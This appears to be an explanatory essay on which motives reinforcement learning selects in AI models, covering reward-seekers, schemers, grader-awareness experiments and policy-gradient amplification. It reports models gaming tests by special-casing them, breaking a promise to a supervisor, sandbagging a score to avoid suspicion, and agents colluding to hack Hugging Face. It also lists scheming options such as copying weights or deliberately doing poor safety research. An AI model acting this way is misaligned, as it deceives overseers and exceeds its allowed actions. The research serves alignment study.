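Cities and universities used lotteries to select people long before anyone tested them in a laboratory. Classical Athens chose its council of 500, its judges and its magistrates by lot. Florence added a lottery in the 1490s and widened the pool of possible officeholders from 200 members of the richest families to about 3,200 citizens. In Basel, powerful families had gained so much control over university appointments that a 1718 law required professors to be chosen by lot from a shortlist of at most three. Berger and colleagues present this combination of shortlist and lottery as a compromise. The lottery makes it harder for a family or faction to place its own people, and the shortlist keeps out the incompetent. But a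 lottery among volunteers doesn't stop people who seek power from nominating themselves, and whoever controls the shortlist still has considerable power.

Term limits reduce entrenchment. In the company with the stubborn managers, requiring everyone to step down after a year would bring the power-seekers' share back from 50% to 25%. It wouldn't go any lower, because ambitious people would still apply more often. Moving officials between posts is a milder version that breaks up their local networks. Both remedies have drawbacks. A leader who can't stay on has less reason to please the public, and influence may shift to permanent staff, or to a faction that can replace one member with another when each term ends.

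Elections let outsiders remove a leader and, in the terms of selectorate theory, make the winning coalition larger. They also reward people who are good at winning elections. Berger and colleagues note that wealthy and powerful people have better chances of standing for office and of gathering the resources to win, so an election can check one officeholder while entrenching the wealthy and powerful as a class.

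Audits reduce the information advantage that Niskanen's bureau relies on. If the legislature knows that an inspection costs $40, it can order 60 and refuse the rest. Information alone doesn't stop misconduct. Ducheyne and De Fruyt (2026), in *Distinguishing Destructive/Toxic from Incompetent Leadership*, argue that destructive leaders can act unchecked wherever reports of misbehaviour have no consequences. Often victims don't report it at all. Researchers quoted by Iowa State University say they tend to find another job instead.

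Rivals have their own reasons to look for misconduct. A faction that wants the leader's job will publicize a scandal that a neutral auditor might miss. Company boards with independent chairs and outside directors also restrain chief executives from overpaying for acquisitions. This protection depends on the rivals continuing to oppose the leader. Ducheyne and De Fruyt describe followers who go along with a destructive leader for the rewards, and a leader with enough rewards to hand out can also buy off the opposition.

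Finally, badly run organizations can fail. Ducheyne and De Fruyt say that a company may tolerate or even reward a destructive leader while results are good, but that the behaviour almost always causes losses in the end, through lower productivity, sick leave, staff turnover and damage to the company's reputation. Competition between companies can therefore remove leaders who rose by competing with their colleagues. But it works slowly, and the leader may have left before the losses arrive. It also has little effect on organizations without competitors, such as a tax office or a ruling party.

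### How far the analogy reaches

Training closely resembles the selection of human leaders in several ways. People who choose leaders reward what they can see, and a grader who reads one answer knows even less about a model than a colleague knows about a new coworker after a week. A trait can also spread because it tends to occur with a useful one, as narcissism apparently does with extraversion and an influence-seeking motive might with skill at debugging. The Machiavellian results are a reason not to assume that weak selection is safe, since a motive can strongly affect how people do a job even when it has little effect on who gets it.

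Self-nomination carries over less well to machine learning. A model doesn't apply to be trained, and a motive inside it doesn't by itself lead to extra attempts at a task. Yet self-nomination is where the human evidence for an advantage is strongest. The other sources of advantage are a weak and inconsistent preference among selectors, and entrenchment, which requires some influence over the next round of selection. Michels's officials had the party's newspapers and money. A trained pattern would need a comparable means of influence, and the human case doesn't show that it has one.

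The largest difference between organizations and training is that people join organizations with motives already formed. A hiring panel can reject a ruthless applicant, but it can't make her slightly less ruthless and test the result, as training constantly does with models. This could help developers, since they can weaken a bad motive without discarding the whole system, provided that the motive affects behaviour they can score. It could also hurt them, because a company can avoid starting with power-hungry people by not hiring any, whereas training can produce a motive that wasn't there at the start.

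Jobs change people too, so the contrast isn't absolute. Michels's socialists began as idealists, and winning seems to have made some of Berger's students greedier. But an employer starts with an adult whose character has formed over decades, and whose colleagues are similar enough to her psychologically to make reasonable guesses about her. Developers start much earlier in the formation of a model's character and can't rely on that similarity.

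AI developers have some tools that employers lack. They can test the same model in thousands of staged situations and restore an earlier version if the current one behaves badly. But people eventually retire or die, so even an entrenched clique of corrupt bureaucrats has to recruit successors, who may not share its aims. A company can copy a model's weights exactly and run them for as long as it likes, so a pattern in those weights has a time limit only if someone imposes one.

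## Which motives reinforcement learning favours

Training can create motives that weren't there at the start, and developers would like to predict which ones. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen proposes doing this by combining how strongly a motive leads to behaviour that gets the motive selected with how likely training was to produce that motive in the first place. He compares this to Bayesian inference, where a conclusion depends on the starting probabilities as well as the evidence.

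### Tracing a motive to its own selection

Mallen's example is a coding agent that earns reward for each test it passes, plus a score from a reward model, which is a second network that judges the quality of answers. He draws a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In simplified form, it looks like this:

agent's actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power → paperclips

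Reward leads to influence in deployment because training strengthens the computations that produced the rewarded actions, and the company then deploys the resulting model. The goal of making paperclips stands for any distant goal that power would help achieve.

A reader can use the graph by choosing a motive, finding its goal on the diagram, and working out what an agent with that motive would do. The arrows then show how far those actions increase the motive's own influence in deployment. An agent that wants to pass tests writes code that passes them, which earns reward and so strengthens the motive. In Christiano's example, an agent that wants paperclips in the distant future also works for reward. We can predict this without knowing what code the agent would write, assuming only that it is competent and that influence leads to paperclips.

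Reinforcement learning can favour a goal even if achieving it doesn't cause selection, because, as Mallen puts it, "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". Suppose the training software records each reward in a log file, and an agent wants the logged number to be high. Changing the log has no effect on training, but passing tests raises both the logged number and the reward that training uses. An agent that passes tests to raise the logged number therefore strengthens its own motive.

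The correlation between the logged number and the reward has to hold even when the agent tries to raise the number. If the agent learns to edit the log directly, the number goes up while the reward stays the same, and training stops favouring the motive. Training can therefore favour a motive in a weak agent but not in a more capable one.

### Three families of motive that fit well

Mallen identifies three main families of motives that can earn the highest reward, or close to it. Fitness-seekers aim at being selected or at a close cause of selection, such as reward. Schemers seek selection because it would help bring about something else they want. Kludges are bundles of narrow motives, such as passing every visible test and writing confident summaries, that together produce highly rewarded behaviour. Some of a kludge's motives may be active only in some settings. Mallen mentions a model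 studied by Anthropic researchers that cheated on coding tasks but behaved well in chat.

Suppose each task has ten tests worth one point each, one of which is faulty and expects a wrong answer. A reward model adds up to 5 points and scores confident summaries higher than honest ones. An agent that just wants to do what the user asked, as the developers intended, passes nine tests, admits that it failed the tenth, and gets 3 points from the reward model, for a total of 12. A reward-seeker or a suitable kludge passes all ten tests by special-casing the faulty one and gets 5 points for a confident summary, for a total of 15.

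On a new kind of task, the 5 points are for short code instead. The user didn't ask for short code, but the rule appears in a file in the agent's working directory. The reward-seeker reads the file and earns 15 again. The other two motives give the agent no reason to shorten its code, so an agent with either one earns only 2 of the 5 points. The schemer behaves like the reward-seeker, except that on one task in twenty it drops the work to pursue its goal in some other way and earns nothing.

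| Motive | Average reward on familiar tasks | Average reward on new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Do what the user asked | 12 | 11 |
| Get reward (reward-seeker) | 15 | 15 |
| Make paperclips eventually (schemer) | 14.25 | 14.25 |
| Pass tests and sound confident (kludge) | 15 | 12 |

The kludge does almost as well as the reward-seeker when new kinds of task are rare, but it falls behind even the schemer when they make up more than a quarter of training.

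Mallen gives a similar reason to doubt that training will produce very piecemeal motives. Whenever an agent knows what would score well under a scoring rule that its habits don't cover, training strengthens more general motives that use that knowledge. He compares this to the way language models learn general patterns instead of memorising every text. But developers may use only a handful of scoring methods, in which case one habit for each could be enough.

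The schemer's lost points also reflect a real weakness. A schemer might try to copy its weights to another computer, strike a deal with its developers, or deliberately do poor safety research, and any of these could reduce its influence. It might also mistake a trap for a real opportunity. In general, the further a goal lies beyond selection on the graph, the more its fitness depends on good planning.

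### Why the intended motive falls behind

On familiar tasks, the intended motive loses 3 points only because the scoring is flawed. If the developers delete the faulty test and make the reward model prefer honest summaries, doing what the user asked will earn as much as seeking reward. Mallen expects accurate scoring to become harder as companies train on more difficult tasks. The developers could also use inoculation prompting, which here means telling the agent during training to satisfy every test, even a faulty one. An agent that follows instructions would then special-case the test without disobeying anyone.

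The intended motive may keep much of its influence even if it earns less reward than other motives, because companies stop training long before a model earns the highest possible reward. A few bad habits could also earn the missing reward, leaving an agent that mostly wants to help but writes special-case code to pass faulty tests.

Training might also change an agent's beliefs without changing its motives. After losing reward for honest failures, a well-meaning agent could come to believe that its developers wanted special-casing all along. It would then act much like a reward-seeker, but it should stop if the developers convince it that they don't want special-casing.

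### How honest tests separate reward-seekers from influence-seekers

Mallen uses "influence-seeker" more narrowly than Christiano does. Mallen's influence-seeker is a fitness-seeker that chooses actions according to how much they cause its own selection, and wants to be selected as an end in itself. A schemer, which Christiano's argument also covers, seeks influence as a means to some other goal. An influence-seeker usually cares about getting through the current round of selection or staying in use during deployment, while a schemer may care about events decades later.

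In ordinary training, a pattern gains influence mainly by earning reward, so reward-seekers and influence-seekers behave alike. Developers can tell them apart by truthfully offering the agent a high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive, when the agent can work out that accepting will lead them to try to remove that tendency before release. If accepting earns 100 and declining earns 15, a reward-seeker should accept, because it cares only about the current episode, while an influence-seeker should decline to stay in use. In another version of the test, the developers give the agent real control over its own training inside an isolated system and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum.

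The test is more informative when the agent accepts. An agent that declines might be an influence-seeker or a schemer, or it might not want to do harm. It could also be a reward-seeker that doesn't believe the offer, since the developers could interrupt the test and withhold the reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that developers could build a reputation for honesty, but warns that training against these tests may just teach a reward-seeker to distrust them.

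Ordinary training may never determine what a pattern would do in such a test. A pattern that has always pursued reward might stop when it detects that earning the next reward will get it removed. It would then be acting as an influence-seeker, even though its earlier behaviour looked exactly like reward-seeking.

Training doesn't always reinforce the actions with the highest average reward. A common technique limits how far one update can change an action's probability, usually to about 20%. Beyond that limit, extra reward brings no extra reinforcement. Suppose the limit takes effect at a reward of 10, and an agent can choose between a certain reward of 5 and a 10% chance of 100. The gamble has a higher average reward, 10 against 5. But the update treats the 100 as 10, so the gamble's average reinforcement is only 1. An influence-seeker would take the certain 5 and gain more influence than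 a reward-seeker that gambles. Redwood Research points out that a pattern that seeks reward but doesn't care much about very large rewards would do the same. Selection against reward-seekers therefore doesn't always favour influence-seekers.

### Considerations beyond fitness

When several motives earn similar rewards, other features of training, which Mallen calls implicit priors, help determine which one a model ends up with. Different priors favour different motives. Mallen told a reader that he knew of little recent research on these priors.

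Patterns learned in pretraining still shape a model's behaviour after reinforcement learning. Pretraining may favour the intended motive, particularly if developers also train the model on a clear description of how they want it to behave. Mallen expects the effect of imitation to weaken as companies do more reinforcement learning.

Simplicity seems to favour fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges, because one general motive might take fewer weights to represent than a long list of narrow ones. But the difference could be small, because a reward-seeker still has to know how to debug code and what each scorer rewards. If "get reward" replaces only a short rule such as "pass the tests", the general motive may not be simpler.

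Christiano's counting argument favours schemers over fitness-seekers because few goals are closely tied to being selected, while many more could motivate scheming. The argument assumes that training tends to produce the most numerous kinds of policy, which is doubtful. Far more functions fit the training data and fail on everything else than fit the data and generalise, so similar reasoning would imply that networks almost never generalise, but they often do.

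Speed favours fitness-seekers over schemers because schemers have to do extra reasoning, which also counted against daemons. Narrow habits may be faster still. Another reader asked whether speed is separate from fitness, since slow reasoning should matter only if it lowers reward. Mallen replied that a network's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can compute in a row before producing each token, whatever the reward. However, a schemer could rely on fast habits most of the time and think about its goal only when something unusual happens.

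Finally, an agent may lose reasoning that it never uses. A schemer needs some computation that makes it seek reward only while doing so serves its long-term goal. If training never offers a better way to reach the goal, that condition makes no difference to its behaviour. The network may lose the condition and become a reward-seeker. It might instead lose its reason for seeking selection but keep seeking it, which would make it an influence-seeker. However, gradient descent doesn't directly weaken a computation that has no effect on the score, so the loss depends on other pressures, such as techniques that shrink unused weights. Influence-seekers could also lose the reasoning that sets them apart from reward-seekers, because ordinary training seldom exercises ways of gaining influence other than earning reward.

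Pretraining and incomplete optimization are probably the most important of these considerations for current models. They suggest that these models have a mixture of intended motives and narrow habits, perhaps with some general reward-seeking.

### Signs of reward-seeking during training

Some models reason about their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one example, the user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed the grader rewarded even ones, and the model followed the grader instead of the user. On evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour, two checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of attempts, and their final actions targeted the grader in 39–42%.

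Using a monitor that reads internal activity, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so thoughts about graders had at least some effect on what that model did.

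Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to motives, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about graders and measured the effect on their behaviour. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which OpenAI's grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double. A second copy learned the reverse. They then compared how often each copy used single quotes:

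gap = rate when the grader prefers single − rate when the grader prefers double

The gap is large and positive for a model that follows the grader, and negative for one that follows users. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that they wouldn't miss changes near 0% or 100%. They had to set users' preferences against the grader's because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

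To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to weak training, partly because the original model already leaned toward the grader.

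Across four o3 checkpoints and 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader grew as training continued. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed little. If later checkpoints had simply learned more from the documents, those gaps should have grown too. The grader gap clearly increased on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

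The method also worked in tests of honesty. In one task, the agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its work. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A test that involved falsifying regulatory reports showed a similar contrast.

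These results are evidence against a kludge made only of narrow habits. The models changed their behaviour to match preferences they had just learned from documents, a change that a fixed habit of using single quotes wouldn't produce. Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests provide further evidence. They followed the grader more than the original models did, even though the documents never mentioned those cheats. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in one model, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 in the other, compared with 2.

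But a broader kludge could include a general habit of pleasing graders, perhaps only in coding, and would then be hard to tell from a reward-seeker. A comment on the LessWrong page for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* suggests that this might arise because pretraining already gives a model concepts of tests and evaluators, which reinforcement learning may strengthen whenever they help to earn reward. The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run on mostly short tasks.

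The experiments don't show influence-seeking in Mallen's sense. Højmark and colleagues note that their measure can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from a schemer that wants it in order to avoid modification or gain influence later, since either could produce the same gap. Separating the two would require making the model choose between reward and staying in use, as an honest test does. Even that may be difficult if the model suspects a test. In one transcript, a model sided with users over the grader because it thought graders would reward it for doing so.

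The closest example of such a choice in their review comes from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, but deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An influence-seeker would give up some of the score to avoid notice, but so would a reward-seeker that expected to lose the whole reward if caught cheating.

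### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave independent investigators access to the agents' reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that could not be solved as intended.

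The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer or its source code. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

The agents were also wrong about how OpenAI would score them. They worked out the answers the test required early on, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had set up no such check, so they could have passed by submitting those answers. Instead, they put enormous effort into satisfying a nonexistent check, while recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task. This is good evidence that beliefs about scoring drove their behaviour, which fits reward-seeking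 better than a simple habit that training had once rewarded.

Pure reward-seeking doesn't explain why the agents were so willing to help one another. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some risked failing those tasks, or ended their runs early, to gather information for the group. One agent reasoned that its chances were already close to zero, so it had little to lose. But others wrote about altruism, or about obeying the collective. A kludge that combines interest in the score with habits of teamwork and persistence fits this behaviour better than a single motive.

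The incident provides little evidence of influence-seeking in the strict sense. Two-thirds of the 100 agents expressed a broader interest in getting infrastructure or credentials, which are forms of power, but they seem to have wanted these mainly to cheat on the test. METR's list of motives doesn't include staying in use or shaping later models. The agents often thought about avoiding automated checks, but they rarely seemed motivated to hide from humans, who could have retrained or withdrawn them. But a competent influence-seeker would probably have stayed out of such a conspicuous attack, so the incident doesn't rule out that some agents were influence-seekers.

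METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes further experiments, such as telling the model that OpenAI researchers will closely monitor its progress. A change in behaviour would show that the model cares about human oversight, but not whether it cares because of its score, its future influence or the researchers' wishes.

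### What the behavioral selection model leaves out

A sufficiently capable agent may reflect on its own goals and change them. The model doesn't cover such reflection, which one of Mallen's readers expected to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AI. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen gives two reasons why fitness-seeking might not survive reflection. An agent that cares only about the current episode has little reason to preserve that goal for later, so even a weak long-term goal could replace it. "Reward" may also stop making sense as a goal once an agent can control the whole reward process. If he is right, training could select a reward-seeker that later becomes a schemer without further selection. But he describes the outcome of reflection as hard to predict, and it might also lead an agent to better values.

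Learning during deployment also complicates the simple graph, which has one training period followed by one deployment. A company may keep updating a model while customers use it, and agents may leave notes that change how later copies behave. Mallen therefore asks how much influence a motive has at a particular time, and includes everything that affected it up to then. This makes the graph more accurate but much harder to use, because each period of deployment changes which motives enter the next. He also thinks very capable AI workers might one day shape new models in such fine detail that we could learn little about the result by reasoning from selection.

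The order of events in training may also matter. A coding agent that tries a crude trick early on, gets caught and loses reward may never try a subtler version that would have worked. Mallen's graph can't easily represent this, because it treats training as one typical episode repeated many times. If each update depends heavily on the patterns already present, two runs with the same reward could favour different motives, depending on which motive gained a small lead first.

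## Why reinforcement learning amplifies whatever starts ahead

A small lead can grow because reinforcement learning strengthens only the behaviour a model produces, and a common behaviour has more chances to earn reward than a rare one. The gap between two motives can therefore widen even when both earn the same reward, which does not happen with equally successful variants in Frank's equation.

### The policy-gradient rule

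Consider a model that faces a single task and has a few options. Each option i has a score θ_i, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(θ_i) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(θ_j) over all options

If option i earns reward r_i, the model's average reward R is the sum of p_j × r_j. Gradient ascent moves each score in proportion to its effect on R. Raising θ_i slightly makes p_i rise at the rate p_i(1 − p_i), while the probability of every other option j falls at the rate p_i × p_j. Adding up the effects on reward gives

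update to θ_i = p_i(r_i − R)

The term r_i − R is the option's advantage, or how far its reward exceeds the average. The factor p_i appears because the model learns from an option only when it tries that option.

Now take two options with the same reward r. The log of the ratio p_1/p_2 is θ_1 − θ_2, so it grows at the rate

p_1(r − R) − p_2(r − R) = (p_1 − p_2)(r − R)

When two options both earn reward r and the model's average reward is R, r − R is positive as long as the model sometimes picks a worse option, so whichever of the two it picks more often increases its lead. The lead stops growing only when the model no longer picks worse options.

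Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that an initial lead widens among any number of options that share the highest reward. They contrast this with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which the probability, rather than the score, changes at the rate p_i(r_i − R), so the ratio between two equally good options stays constant. The lead widens because training uses ordinary gradient ascent on softmax scores. Natural gradient ascent would remove this effect.

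### A worked example

Suppose that the coding agent repairs the bug in 6% of its attempts, special-cases the tests in 4%, and fails in 90%. Repairs and special-casing both earn 1, and failure earns 0. The average reward is 0.10, so the updates are

- repair: 0.06 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.054
- special-case: 0.04 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.036
- fail: 0.90 × (0 − 0.10) = −0.090

After one step of size 1, the success rate rises from 10% to about 11.3%. The share of successes that are real repairs rises only from 60% to 60.4%, but this change compounds over further steps.

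Barzdukas and colleagues found a shortcut for following it through a whole run. With very small steps, exp(−θ_i) changes at the rate −(r_i − R)/Z, which doesn't depend on the option's own score. Two options with equal rewards therefore change at the same rate, and exp(−θ_1) − exp(−θ_2) stays constant. If each starting score is the log of the starting probability, exp(−θ) starts at 1/0.06 = 16.67 for repairs and 1/0.04 = 25 for special-casing, and the gap between them stays 8.33.

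The three updates also add up to zero, so the sum of the scores never changes. Together, these two facts determine the split at any success rate. At 90% success, for example, the values have fallen to 2.42 and 10.75, a ratio of 4.44, so about 82% of successes are repairs.

| Success rate | Repairs, as a share of successes | Special-casing, as a share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 60% | 40% |
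| 50% | 69% | 31% |
| 90% | 82% | 18% |
| 99% | 92% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 3% |

In this example the split keeps moving towards 100:0. The amplification is beneficial, since the agent ends up repairing almost every bug even though the tests never penalised special-casing. If the agent had started with 4% repairs and 6% special-casing, the table would be the same with the last two columns swapped.

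### Chance and unequal rewards

Developers can't compute the exact average over everything a model might do, so they train it on a few sampled attempts, and chance can put one option ahead. Geodesic, an AI safety organisation in Cambridge, England, published simulations of this in July 2026. When two equally rewarded options started at the same probability, different runs ended up favouring different options, depending on which one the first few samples contained. The runs differed less with larger batches and smaller steps, because the updates were then closer to the exact gradient.

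Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, found the same thing with GRPO, a widely used method that compares several attempts at the same problem. In a small artificial task with three correct answers, all three started out equally likely, but training collapsed onto an arbitrary one. They add that rare answers may never recover. If the model makes eight attempts per problem, an answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of batches, and in the rest it gets no reward.

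Lochab and colleagues propose a penalty that pushes correct answers back towards equal probability. On one set of competition mathematics problems, it raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points. Developers can therefore counteract the amplification, but a penalty of this kind boosts less common ways of succeeding whether they are good or bad. In the coding example, it would tend to pull special-casing back up towards half of all successes.

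A method that starts ahead can gain faster even when it earns less reward. In another of Geodesic's models, an honest method earns 0.8 on average, because the AI can solve only 80% of the tasks honestly, while a cheat always works and earns 1. If the AI starts with the honest method at 9%, the cheat at 1% and failure at 90%, the average reward is 0.082. The updates to the two methods' scores are then about 0.065 for honesty and 0.009 for cheating, so the honest method's score rises about seven times as fast.

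Later, once the AI has stopped failing and uses the honest method 97% of the time and the cheat 3%, the average reward is 0.806. The honest method now earns less than average, so training starts to weaken it. In Geodesic's exact-gradient simulations, a favourable start can make the AI learn the honest method first, but the cheat replaces it if training goes on for long enough. With sampling, some runs from starts that looked safe found the cheat early and learned it without learning the honest method first.

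Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that training with the exact gradient always reaches the best option eventually. But it may take a very long time. In their example, three options earned rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best option started with a probability of 5% and the second best with 1%, the policy was close to the best policy after 100 steps. With those two probabilities swapped, it needed more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second-best option.

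Starting rare slows a rival much more under the softmax rule than in a population. Suppose a leader with 99% of attempts gets a reward of 0.98, and a rival with the other 1% gets a reward of 1. The rival needs about 2,700 steps of size 1 to catch up, and about 25,000 if it starts at 0.1%. Under the replicator equation, it needs about 230 and 345 steps from the same starting points. These step counts don't translate into lengths of real training runs, but the comparison suggests how a leader could stay ahead of a slightly better rival until the developers stop training.

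### Motives that look alike in training

The same arithmetic applies to motives if a model is a mixture of them and each one determines how the model acts. A motive's reward is then the average reward of the actions it leads to, so two motives that lead to the same actions in training get the same reward.

Geodesic simulated three patterns of thinking: one ineffective, one aligned, and one misaligned. The misaligned pattern did as well as the aligned one in training but behaved differently elsewhere. Runs that began with different mixtures of the aligned and misaligned patterns were indistinguishable by their success during training, but only the run that started with more aligned than misaligned thinking behaved well outside training.

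Suppose the 6% in the worked example are attempts where the coding agent wants to help the user, and the 4% are attempts where it wants influence and expects good code to bring it. Both kinds of attempt produce the same repairs. By the time the agent succeeds 99% of the time, the desire to help drives 92% of the successes. If the starting figures were reversed, the desire for influence would drive 92% of them, and the developers would see the same rise in the success rate.

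Geodesic also suggests why a scheming motive that starts far ahead might still lose to a sincere one. A schemer sometimes defects, so a scheming motive predicts good behaviour a little less reliably than a sincere motive does. When the model behaves well, training may then give more of the credit to the sincere motive. This is speculative, and it wouldn't apply to a schemer that never defects in training.

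These toy models all give each option or motive its own score. A language model also uses softmax to choose each token, but its scores come from billions of shared weights, so an update to one behaviour also changes others. Geodesic warns that the exact dynamics depend on the softmax set-up and that toy models don't prove the same effects occur in language models.

### Training on one label and losing the other

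Barzdukas and colleagues tested part of this picture on small language models. They first fine-tuned a model with one billion weights to imitate two characters answering multiple-choice science questions. Each question was labelled A or B, and the same questions appeared under both labels. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. After this stage, the model gave its name as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise.

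The next step was reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, which rewarded correct answers but not the use of either name. The model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65% before any of this training. On B, its accuracy fell from 40% to zero because it always answered as Alice, even though it still had the knowledge to answer correctly. Training on B instead had the opposite effect.

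The effect held up under several changes:

- With a model of 27 billion weights, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on the trained label and fell from 44% to zero on the other.
- The researchers replaced the labels with two different kinds of question, and training on one kind still drove the other to zero.
- When the characters differed in the language they reasoned in, rather than in name, training on B made the model reason in Chinese on 95% of A questions, up from 40%. Accuracy on A fell from 55% to 11%.
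- In a version with twenty characters, each of which answered three labels out of six, training on three labels selected the one character that answered all of them. Accuracy on the other three labels fell to zero.

The experiment shows that training can select between whole sets of behaviours, including behaviours it never scores. An influence-seeking motive could therefore grow stronger if it came with something useful. The drop to zero doesn't show that a head start matters, because Bob earned nothing on the A questions and would have lost even with a large one.

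Another of their experiments comes closer to testing a head start. The researchers labelled questions with years from 2024 to 2027 and taught a model three policies, each of which was to answer questions up to a different year and refuse later ones. In the fine-tuning data, 80% of the examples came from the 2024 policy, 15% from the 2025 policy and 5% from the 2026 policy. After fine-tuning, the model followed the 2024 policy 78% of the time.

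Reinforcement learning on questions from 2025 eliminated that lead, because the 2024 policy refused them all and received no reward. The other two policies could both answer, so they received equal rewards, and the 2025 policy, which had started ahead of the 2026 policy, reached 81% of responses. Its ratio to the 2026 policy rose from three to one in the fine-tuning data to at least four to one. The equation predicts a change in this direction, but the change is small and the experiment wasn't designed to measure it. Further training on 2026 questions raised the 2026 policy to 96%. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout.

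Barzdukas and colleagues had in mind a deceptive model that behaves well on anything that might be training data. Frequent retraining might only change that model's estimate of where training ends. The model in their study does not reason this way, and the researchers installed every policy in it. The result therefore shows what selection could do with such a policy, but not that ordinary training produces one.

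### Evidence from less artificial training

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained small language models from scratch on several collections of solved mathematics problems, each with a recognisable format. During reinforcement learning, each model quickly converged on one format, usually the one that gave the most correct answers rather than the most common one. One model converged on a format that made up 28% of its answers at the start, even though another made up 62%.

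In one exception, the researchers doubled the amount of the more common format in pretraining. This barely changed the starting mixture, but that format now won, even though it was less accurate at the start and the model ended up worse at mathematics than the other model. So a less rewarding pattern can win in a real training run. No one could have predicted this from the format's starting share of answers, which was similar in both cases. Something else about how well the model had learned each format must have mattered.

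Reinforcement learning can amplify different patterns in different situations. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a model two ways of solving arithmetic puzzles. Working forwards suited one type of puzzle and working backwards suited the other, but the model initially chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning taught it to match the method to the puzzle, and its accuracy rose to at least 95% on both types. Even when 90% of the training puzzles favoured working forwards, it kept working backwards on the rest. Similarly, if a model can tell two kinds of task apart, an influence-seeking pattern could become dominant in one and stay rare in the other.

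A head start can also fade. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another copy on the same number about AIs that behave badly. Both copies then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training. The first copy still chose the better action more often on questions close to the documents, but the two copies showed no consistent difference in realistic conversations and agent tasks.

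The gap between the two copies mostly disappeared, whereas the equation predicts that it would have widened if the documents had created rival motives that were active throughout training. The motives may never have been active while the model was solving equations, or reading about a behaviour may give that behaviour a much smaller lead than practising it does. OpenAI also notes that there may have been too few documents. In any case, the result makes it risky to assume that reinforcement learning will amplify whatever disposition a model already has.

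*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes earlier findings that training with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are good, can improve Qwen2.5-Math's performance at mathematics, with less consistent benefits in other models. One explanation is that each update usually limits the relative change in an action's probability to 20%, so an action at 50% can rise by 10 percentage points, but an action at 1% can rise by only 0.2. Random updates might therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do, which in this case was good mathematics.

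The explanation is in dispute. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), other researchers attributed the gains to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation, and found that random rewards sometimes made models worse. Some runs without the limit also did well. If the explanation is even partly right, a leading pattern can grow stronger without seeking anything or receiving more reward than other patterns.

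### Why varied training can favour general motives

So far each pattern has had a fixed reward, but patterns also improve with practice. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, adds this to the mathematics in order to ask when training will produce a reward-seeker. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't, so that

average reward = p × s_R + (1 − p) × s_L

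Here p is the probability that the model reasons about reward, s_R is its average reward when it does, and s_L is its average reward when it relies on habits specific to the task. The post calls s_R − s_L the skill gap. Its equations resemble the replicator equation, which for two variants is

change in p = p(1 − p)(s_R − s_L)

Reward-seeking spreads while the skill gap is positive. But both skills are changing too, and each improves faster the more attempts use it.

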